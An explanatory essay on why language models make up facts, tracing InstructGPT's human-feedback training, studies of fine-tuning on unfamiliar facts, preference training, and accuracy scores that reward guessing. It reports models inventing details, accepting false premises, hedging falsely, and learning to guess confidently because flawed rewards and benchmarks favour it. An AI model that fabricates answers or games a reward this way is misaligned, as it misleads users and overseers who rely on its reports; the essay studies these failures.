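In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. InstructGPT is GPT-3 with further training on human feedback. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the change as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

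In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method OpenAI had developed for summarization to almost any written request. They judged a model by whether it does what its user wants. By that standard, a made-up fact is the same kind of failure as an insult or an ignored instruction.

### The argument from the user's intention

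The argument has four steps.

1. People who give a model an instruction also want things that they don't spell out, including a true answer.
2. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.
3. When a model makes up facts, its training has therefore produced something its user did not want, which is a failure of alignment.
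4. Training on people's judgments of the output brings a model closer to what users want, so it should reduce made-up facts.

Because of the mismatch in step 2, Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned".

Ouyang and colleagues assume that a user wants a true answer unless the request suggests otherwise, since people sometimes want invention. Generation, a category that includes stories and advertisements, made up 45.6 percent of the prompts that OpenAI used to train its reward model. The instructions for labelers allow a model to invent a context when someone asks for an email to Socrates, but not to add, in a reply to a real email, that the sender is free next weekend. The researchers also chose to let InstructGPT write a dishonest response if a user asks for one.

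Labelers had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9 percent of test prompts. A labeler who sees the article about Dorn's bridge can't know whether a lawyer or a taxpayer pasted it in. OpenAI's customers may also want different things from the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

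In an example from the InstructGPT paper's appendix, the prompt contains three paragraphs of a news article about unemployment and asks for one good sign and one bad sign for the job market. GPT-3 instead continued the article, adding statistics and an economist's quotation that were not in the passage. This is a reasonable way to continue a news article, but it is useless to the person who asked the question.

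InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, as requested, but the first says that recent job gains were greater than in earlier months, although the passage says the pace of gains had slowed. The different objectives explain GPT-3's output well, but InstructGPT followed the instruction and still contradicted its source. Even the labeler's example answer misstates the number of jobless claims as 860,000 instead of the 866,000 in the passage.

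### The objection that the model lacks the ability

A model that was never given Dorn's age can't state it, whatever its training objective. One could therefore object that "Dorn, 63" is a failure of ability, like a wrong answer to a hard sum, and that calling it misalignment adds nothing.

The objection explains why the model doesn't print "58" but not why it prints "63". A user who wants Dorn's age would presumably rather read that the article doesn't give it than read a wrong number. But writing that also requires an ability, since the model has to recognize that the fact is missing.

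Results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, suggest that GPT-3 had some ability to recognize when it was uncertain but seldom used it. Ouyang and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt with six sample questions and answers, and 28.4 percent of its answers were true. When they added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the figure rose to 43.8 percent. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, falling from 25.1 to 24.2 percent. The instruction led GPT-3 to withhold some false answers but did not make it give more correct ones. Over half of its answers were still false, either because it could not tell that it was uncertain or because it was bad at following instructions.

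OpenAI similarly describes fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Fine-tuning used less than 2 percent as much computation and data as pretraining, which leaves little room to teach a model new facts. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

A model's ability still matters, though. Labelers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But although feedback had made the small model much more useful to people, the model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size.

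The misalignment argument is therefore strongest when a model could have abstained or had the correct answer available. In summarization, the answer is available because the document is in the prompt. The model may misread the document, but it doesn't have to guess at facts from memory.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of the model on a test page. The labelers also wrote some prompts, particularly at the start, when few customers were submitting instructions.

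For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model learned from these pairs with the same kind of loss Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeler each, to save money.

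Reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts then increased

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)],

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model before reinforcement learning, and z is text from the pretraining collection. The part in the left-hand brackets has the same form as the reward that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. It raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point.

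The right-hand term is ordinary next-token training on web text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because without it the model got worse at tasks such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. They call this decline an "alignment tax". InstructGPT's training still includes the objective they call misaligned, and they acknowledge that this may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the pretraining text contains it.

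The models that customers used differed slightly from those in the InstructGPT paper, though OpenAI notes that it had trained them on the same feedback with a similar method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later reported, based on OpenAI's description, that the API model text-davinci-002 came from a supervised method called FeedME, while text-davinci-003 came from RLHF. The InstructGPT paper's results for RLHF may therefore not apply to every model that OpenAI sold as following instructions.

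### Measuring truthfulness instead of honesty

Ouyang and colleagues begin the paper with the aim of a helpful, honest and harmless model, but in their evaluation they replace honesty with truthfulness. Measuring honesty would require comparing what a model writes with its "belief" about the correct answer, and "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". They therefore measure whether the model's statements about the world are true. The version published at the NeurIPS conference defines an aligned model as "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and cites Askell and colleagues, who had written "honest".

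The substitution is practical, but it no longer separates ignorance from deception, because a truth check gives the same result for "Dorn, 63" in either case.

Ouyang and colleagues used two measures of truthfulness and noted that these capture only a small part of what the word means. One was TruthfulQA. The other was a yes-or-no label, "hallucination", which labelers applied on closed-domain tasks when the output contained information that was not in the input. This is the summarization researchers' standard, and it measures agreement with a source, although Ouyang and colleagues had just defined truthfulness as agreement with the world.

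The instructions for the final evaluation define a truthful output more broadly, as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". They give three kinds of example:

- In summarization, the model should avoid "making up details that are not part of the input description".
- The model should not state clear falsehoods about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has been in prison.
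- The model should not mislead. If someone asks why Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise and not say "It's not totally clear".

These rules can conflict. In a summary of the bridge article, "costs 4 million" follows the summarization rule but is false. Under the guidance on helpfulness, a model should also not assume context beyond what the user gave it, except for "things like facts about the world". A labeler could take this as permission to include Dorn's real age.

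The table describes a user who asked for a summary that includes the mayor's age. It compares what that user probably wants with the label a strict labeler would give.

| Output | What the user would probably think | "Hallucination" label |
|---|---|---|
| "the council rejected it" | unwanted | yes |
| "Dorn, 58" | what they asked for | yes |
| "Dorn, 63" | unwanted | yes |
| "costs 4 million" | depends on why they want the summary | no |
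| "the article does not give her age" | disappointing, but better than a wrong age | no |

For "Dorn, 58", the measure conflicts with the definition it is meant to implement, because the labeler records a hallucination even if the user wanted the age.

Neither the hallucination label nor TruthfulQA counts invented answers to open questions. If a user asks how old Dorn is without pasting in an article, and the model invents an age, the label doesn't apply because the task isn't closed-domain, and TruthfulQA covers only common misconceptions. Open questions of this kind made up 12.4 percent of the reward-model prompts. Labelers could still rank an invented answer lower if they noticed it.

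### The published scores

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT hallucinated on 21 percent of closed-domain tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. These figures combine three model sizes, which a chart in the paper's appendix shows separately.

Summarization, closed question answering and extraction together made up only 8.7 percent of the reward-model prompts. Labelers classified 19.4 percent of the reward-model training prompts and 11.8 percent of the test prompts as closed-domain, a category that can include other tasks, such as replying to an email. Even by this broader count, the hallucination rate covers only about an eighth of the test prompts.

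OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also included scores for SFT alone. A copy on a personal website preserves them, and they appear below as percentages.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, closed-domain (lower is better) | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

The copy appears accurate. Its toxicity scores match the paper's for the largest models to three decimal places, although according to its caption the results combine all sizes. A news item, *a kinder gentler language model*, repeats the figures 41.3 and 22.4 but attributes them to the toxicity test.

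InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17.2 percent in this table and 21 percent in the paper, while GPT-3's is the same in both. None of the documents explains the difference. The figures may belong to different models, since OpenAI trained versions with and without the pretraining term and the paper plots their hallucination rates separately. By either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3, or less.

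The result for SFT is harder to reconcile with the argument for human feedback. Training only to imitate human-written answers (SFT) reduced hallucinations by 81 percent relative to GPT-3, whereas the full procedure, which also trained on human preferences, reduced them by 58 percent.

### Whether RLHF increased fabrication

The table does not show that RLHF raised the hallucination rate from 7.8 to 17.2 percent, because reinforcement learning started from a different model than the SFT model in the table. The SFT model went through the labelers' answers 16 times, while the starting model went through them twice, with pretraining text making up 10 percent of the mix. The starting model may already have hallucinated more than the SFT model did.

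The pretraining term used during reinforcement learning may also have contributed. On TruthfulQA with the sample questions, an automatic judge rated more answers as both true and informative when they came from the versions trained without this term, at all three model sizes. For the largest models, the rates were 75 percent without the term and 69 percent with it. This evidence is only indirect, because TruthfulQA measures a different kind of error from adding details to a summary.

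SFT may also have had an advantage because it wrote less. The labelers' answers to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and their answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. A model that imitates short answers has less room to add unsupported details. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that very short or degenerate responses might explain why the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred in their toxicity tests. They did not test whether short responses also explained the hallucination results.

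SFT's poor result on TruthfulQA is partly due to how answers were scored. OpenAI's figures of 41.3 percent for InstructGPT and 22.4 percent for GPT-3 fit the paper's statement that InstructGPT was "truthful and informative" about twice as often as GPT-3. If the table reports that combined score, "I have no comment" counts as a failure because it is uninformative. Readers can use the paper's appendix to separate false answers from uninformative ones. The percentages below are for the largest models and come from an automatic judge.

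| Model and prompt | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, sample questions | 71.6 | 3.3 | 25.1 |
| SFT, sample questions | 48.5 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| InstructGPT, sample questions | 28.8 | 2.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3, with instruction to abstain | 56.2 | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| SFT, with instruction to abstain | 14.8 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| InstructGPT, with instruction to abstain | 39.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 |

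With the instruction to abstain, SFT gave the fewest informative true answers and also the fewest false ones. How good this looks depends on whether the aim is to answer as many questions as possible or to avoid fabrication. SFT was the more cautious model on both measures in the announcement, so they conflict less than they seem to.

InstructGPT scored lower on TruthfulQA when people rated its answers than OpenAI's paper had reported in January 2022. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who had created the benchmark, collected these ratings for a random subset of answers early that year. The automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 trained on earlier human ratings, had overestimated both truthfulness and informativeness. The three researchers suggest that the judge had learned to associate hedging with truth, and InstructGPT hedged often. Its long answers also tended to mention a relevant fact without asserting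 it, which may have made them look informative.

OpenAI then collected human ratings, and Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin for pointing out the problem. They call the improvement "small but significant" in their results, but still write "about twice as often" in the introduction. The published version has only "more often". Evans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that OpenAI had made large improvements by fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback and demonstrations.

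The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in step 4. Fine-tuning on human data greatly reduced unsupported additions in closed-domain tasks, and demonstrations alone can account for the reduction. RLHF seems to have helped the model give true and informative answers to questions about common misconceptions, but the size of the gain depends on the judge and the prompt.

### Training that put helpfulness first

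OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about".

The reward model had therefore learned from people following a different rule. A labeler who puts helpfulness first might choose a summary with "Dorn, 63" over one that says her age is missing. In the final evaluation, the researchers would have wanted the opposite choice.

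The final instructions also let labelers make an exception and prefer a much more helpful output that was slightly less truthful, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest SFT model 73 percent of the time overall, even though SFT models hallucinated less on closed-domain tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training because putting truthfulness or harmlessness first would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it might then have refused harmless ones too. The right level of caution also varies between uses, so they left the problem for later work. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well RLHF works when labelers put truth first during training.

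### Hedging and false premises

The instructions encouraged labelers to reward humility, which may have led InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, then listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. It eventually mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated, which Ouyang and colleagues consider the likely outcome. They suspect that labelers tended to reward hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

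A hedge can be false. InstructGPT often wrote that a question was hard to settle because it depended on several factors. Evans and colleagues count such an answer as false if those factors don't explain the difficulty. They describe the disclaimers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models as sometimes appropriate and sometimes "bogus". If a model hedges every answer, its user also can't tell from the hedges which ones to doubt.

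InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain come out of its altered state. It invented further theories about fuelling the body and giving the meditator a new sensory experience, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The answer is full of caution, yet it never says that eating socks isn't important. It makes the same mistake as the answer "It's not totally clear" that the instructions prohibit in the question about Clinton. (GPT-3's reply was that eating socks gives a taste of "the essence of enlightenment". Ouyang and colleagues caution that they had not prompted it to answer questions, and that they chose the prompts to show particular faults.)

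A definition based on the user's intention is hard to apply when a question has a false premise, because an answer that follows the question literally will be wrong. If a user asks why the council rejected Dorn's bridge, when the council actually approved it, a list of reasons fits the request, but the user would presumably rather learn of the approval.

Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. They believe that having people look for prompts that make the model fail, and adding these to the training data, could greatly reduce both this fault and excessive hedging. That should work for the socks question, since any labeler can see what is wrong with it. It would be less reliable for the bridge question, because a labeler who doesn't know how the council voted may reward the invented reasons.

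## Fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer beyond its knowledge

From 2021 onward, some researchers argued that alignment training can teach a model to make things up when labelers who know more than the model write correct answers that it has no basis for.

Researchers judged an answer by whether the model had the knowledge to give it. Suppose a user asks how old Mayor Dorn is without pasting in the article, and the model has never come across her age. By this standard, the model hallucinates if it wrongly answers "63", and also if it guesses "58" and happens to be right. Answering "costs 4 million" is not a hallucination if the model learned that price from the newspaper. The standard is hard to apply because someone has to find out what the model knows.

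### How a correct answer can teach guessing

Suppose a labeler looks up Dorn's age and writes "Mayor Dorn is 58" as an example answer.

1. The answer is true, but nothing in the model's pretraining data supports it.
2. SFT raises the probability of that answer. The model may memorize Dorn's age, but it may also become more likely to answer any question about a mayor's age with a plausible number.
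3. Few example answers say "I don't know", because labelers can look up what they don't know.
4. When a user asks about another mayor, the model writes a sentence of the same form and fills in a number.

Leo Gao made an early version of this argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to imitate demonstrations, as SFT does. Let h be something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, and let x be what the demonstrator writes. A model that imitates as well as it can will produce x with probability

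P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

The model in effect picks a value of h at random, according to the probability it assigns to each value, and then writes what a person who had observed that value would write. In Gao's words, it will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". A person who knows that Dorn is 58 states her age without hedging, so the model picks an age and states it without hedging too.

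The mismatch affects more than factual answers. A well-informed demonstrator seldom requests clarification, so the model will seldom request it either, although it needs clarification more often. Similarly, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator if it imitates a demonstrator who is good at it. If the model has knowledge that the demonstrator lacks, it will imitate the demonstrator's ignorance. Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because imitation doesn't reward calibration.

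John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The technology news site The Decoder reports his example. If the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has the answer stored, it learns to give answers it has stored. If they include a question about the name of the film about Han Solo and the model has not stored the title, it learns to answer without the information it needs. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has more stored knowledge than they do.

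Gao's argument holds even for perfect imitation, whereas Schulman's depends on how training generalizes from one unfamiliar question to others. Neither argument implies that a model will forget facts it already had. OpenAI's SFT model had the lowest hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks, but it isn't a counterexample, because on those tasks the same document was available to both the labeler and the model.

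### Schulman's ranking of answers

Labelers can show a model how to express doubt or reject a false premise. They can't show it when to do so, because they don't know where its knowledge ends. Schulman proposed to teach this with reinforcement learning, using a reward that ranks answers from best to worst as follows:

- correct and confident
- correct but hedged
- no answer
- wrong but hedged
- wrong and confident

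Suppose a confident answer scores 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and abstaining scores 0 (the numbers are invented). If the model has probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 3p − 2 on average and a hedged one scores p − 0.5. The model then does best to answer confidently when p is above 0.75, hedge when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, and abstain when p is below 0.5. A model that assigns equal probability to forty ages for Dorn has only a 1/40 chance of being right, so it should abstain.

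OpenAI's reward model at the time gave no such scores. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that it predicted which of two answers people would prefer but indicated little about how much better that answer was. Labelers sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, and long answers mixed true and false statements. He said people approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Gao also saw reinforcement learning as a partial remedy, since an overconfident model should earn less reward. But a model can exploit a flawed reward, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model (the β term in OpenAI's formula) discourages improvements in calibration as much as any other change.

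### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Others repeated the conjecture, including Goldberg (2023) in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

To find out which facts the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the other facts by whether the most probable answer was always, sometimes or never right.

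They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and its accuracy on the test was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. The following equation fits the results well:

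accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them costs about 4 percentage points.

The damage to accuracy was greatest when the model knew none of the facts in the fine-tuning set. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the set.

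| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions | Questions the model had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5, then 40.0 | 98.7, then 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6, then 43.2 | 98.4, then 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5, then 25.8 | 95.6, then 55.8 |

Fine-tuning worked better on facts the model sometimes got right than on facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

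They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The percentages below are shares of all test questions, calculated from the accuracy and answer rates they report for a set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
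| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The new labels eliminated well over half of the wrong answers, at a cost of 4 to 7 points in correct ones.

### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model was trained on one kind of fact it didn't know, such as where a place is, it also made more errors on other kinds of questions, such as who founded an organization. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

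However, their main test measures how training changes the model's accuracy, while Schulman's argument concerns questions to which the model never had the answer. Except in the experiment with "I don't know", the model answered every question both before and after training, but after training it gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

Kang and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response resembles the ones it was trained to give to other questions it couldn't answer. If those responses were confident facts, the model will confidently make up an answer, and if they were "I don't know", it will tend to abstain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.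 A model that has just learned that one mayor is 58 might then give the same age for other people.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested explanations for the loss of known facts. They reproduced the effect in newer, openly available models, then taught a small model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. If answering unfamiliar questions were itself the cause, both kinds should do equal harm. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

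The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. In their simplified account of the model's memory, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by

η · ⟨u_y, uₐ − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the size of the training step, k_new and k_old are the model's internal vectors for the new and old subjects, u_y and uₐ are vectors for the answer y and the new fact's answer, and ū is an average over the answers the model currently predicts. The right-hand factor measures how similar the model's vectors for the two subjects are. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece can make it place Milan there too. The factor is much smaller for a random identifier and Milan.

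This is good evidence that behavior cloning didn't cause the forgetting, at least for places and countries. But it doesn't show whether behavior cloning teaches a model to answer "Dorn, 63" when it never learned the mayor's age, because Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had once answered the question correctly.

The proposed remedies also target forgetting. One, self-distillation, penalizes the model during fine-tuning if its token probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

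### Preference training and longer answers

The next stage of alignment training can also add false claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024) had models write short biographies and used an automatic checker to count the true and false claims. For training, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

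Lin and colleagues first gave a model with 7 billion parameters access to retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4 percent. But when they fine-tuned the model on these better biographies, it scored 35.7 percent without retrieval, compared with 37.9 percent after fine-tuning on its own, less accurate ones. The gap was wider with DPO. A model trained to prefer the biographies written with retrieval scored 23.5 percent, while one trained to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies scored 41.6 percent. Lin and colleagues think this probably happened because the retrieved documents contained facts the model didn't know, though they did not test its knowledge fact by fact, as Gekhman and colleagues had.

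They then studied general alignment training with a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows its results on biographies.

| Training | Correct claims (percent) | Correct per biography | False per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with sample biographies in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
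| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary SFT doubled the number of false claims, and DPO added more. The model also made more correct claims at each stage, so a reader who wants detail may still prefer the later versions. On two other sets of factual requests, DPO again increased the number of false claims, but on one the share of correct claims rose from 38.6 to 41.6 percent.

Length accounts for only part of the increase in false claims. DPO made the biographies 22 percent longer, but false claims in them rose by 31 percent. In three other tests, it made answers 64 to 69 percent longer. The SFT model had judged which answers were better, so these results show a model's preference for detail, not people's. Human labelers had shown a similar preference when they compared OpenAI's summaries.

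Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. Training a model on human judgments may therefore encourage it to write assertively.

FLAME changes both stages of training, SFT and DPO. A model first identifies the requests that call for facts. For these, SFT uses answers that the pretrained model wrote itself, which should keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data. For all other requests, it uses human answers. DPO then adds pairs in which the preferred answer has a larger share of claims that a retrieval-based checker supports. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as the ordinary one and made fewer false claims. It still made about twice as many false claims per biography as the pretrained model did when prompted with sample biographies. For a little-known actress, it wrote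 a shorter biography with fewer errors, but it didn't say that it knew little about her.

### Refusals after reinforcement fine-tuning

Newer reasoning models are trained with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program checks the model's answers, often to math problems, and rewards the correct ones. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether this training makes models less likely to say that a problem has no answer.

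They trained four small open models on problems from mathematics competitions and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions, and one model's refusal rate on word problems with no solution dropped from 30 to 8 percent. Refusals fell because every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess could earn 1. Gao had expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration, but this reward never favored abstaining.

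Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which a refusal earned a reward of 1. They made most of these by removing a necessary fact, making it vague, or adding an impossible condition. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refused unanswerable mathematics | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Solved answerable competition problems |
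|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, then 73 | 1, then 94 | 55, then 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2, then 90 | 9, then 99 | 57, then 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0, then 75 | 1, then 70 | 15, then 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0, then 1 | 16, then 35 | 57, then 47 |

The smallest model needed 30 percent unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. On four other sets of answerable problems, scores fell by at most 5 points.

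The evidence from Shi and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Nobody could answer the factual questions (one asks where all aliens are located), so a model could refuse them without recognizing gaps in its own knowledge. The answerable tests contain no general factual questions, so they couldn't show whether a model had begun to refuse those too. On answerable problems, a refusal and a wrong answer still both earned 0, so a model that lacked the skill to solve one lost nothing by guessing.

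Training of this kind should help the model abstain when a user pastes in the bridge article and asks for Dorn's age, which the article leaves out. It gives less reason to expect the model to abstain when the user asks it to give his age from memory.

### Signals of what a model knows

Rewarding abstention can only work if a model has some internal signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one test, they showed a model an answer it had proposed and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they called P(True). In another, they trained a model to predict, before it answered, the probability that it knew the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

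Large models did well at both. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, as it should if the question is about Dorn's age and an article in the prompt states it. But P(IK) was less well calibrated on kinds of question not included in its training. Gekhman and colleagues later used P(True) to pick out facts that PaLM 2-S didn't know. It was less accurate than their 170 trial answers, judging by how many of the supposedly unknown facts the model got right after fine-tuning. But the trial answers have to be compared with the correct answer, so they can help prepare training data but can't warn a user that the model doesn't know something.

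Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a possible mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognizable concepts. When a user asks a question, one group of features is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the first group. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model claimed he played chess.

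This suggests how a model can make things up about people it has heard of. A name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. If Dorn's name appeared in many articles about her bridge and none gave her age, the model might recognize her and answer "63". The intervention on Batkin is strong evidence that these features influence whether the model answers, but it comes from one model, and the researchers' methods reveal only part of what happens inside it.

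### What counted as a fix

On this account, developers should match the training answers to what the model knows and reward it for abstaining when it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to the model's pretraining knowledge. A developer who finds facts the model doesn't know in the fine-tuning data can delete those examples or change their answers to "I don't know". Deletion is simpler, but it removes examples that could teach the model to abstain.

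Neither step would correct "costs 4 million" if the model had learned that price from many copies of the newspaper article. That price would count as knowledge in every test described here.

Matching the answers also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort one dataset of short questions, and a paragraph with a dozen claims is much harder to sort. The labels also fit only the model the developer tested. If one model fails to give Dorn's age in 170 attempts, "I don't know" is a suitable training answer for it. A later model may have learned her age during pretraining, and the same label would then train it to withhold an answer it could give.

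## The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing

A developer who has trained a model to write "I don't know" usually compares the new version with the old one by running both on standard tests. Most of these tests use accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the old version guessed the ages of forty mayors and got one right, a new version that answers "I don't know" to all forty will score one point lower.

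In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a general explanation of hallucination in two parts. They argue that pretraining would lead a model to produce falsehoods even if its training data contained none, and that accuracy scores then reward guessing. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, presents the argument to general readers in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), online on 22 April 2026.

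The mathematics is nearly the same in both versions, but the revision is more cautious about the remedy. The preprint describes an "epidemic" of penalizing uncertain answers that "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks score them. The *Nature* version says that progress "may depend as much on what we measure as on what we build". It also adds an experiment with four models and a concession that users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.

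### An abstract set of errors

Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute over what a hallucination is. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts and errors. Their main theorem holds for any such division, so it needs no source document. To study hallucinations, they count every text with at least one plausible falsehood as an error. A summarization researcher could instead count every summary that contains an unsupported detail.

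The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. By the standards of summarization research, the BBC articles in XSum would violate this assumption, because about three quarters of the journalists' own summaries contain details the articles don't support. Ordinary web text violates it too, since it contains many falsehoods. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" treats its results as minimums because such errors are expected to make a model worse.

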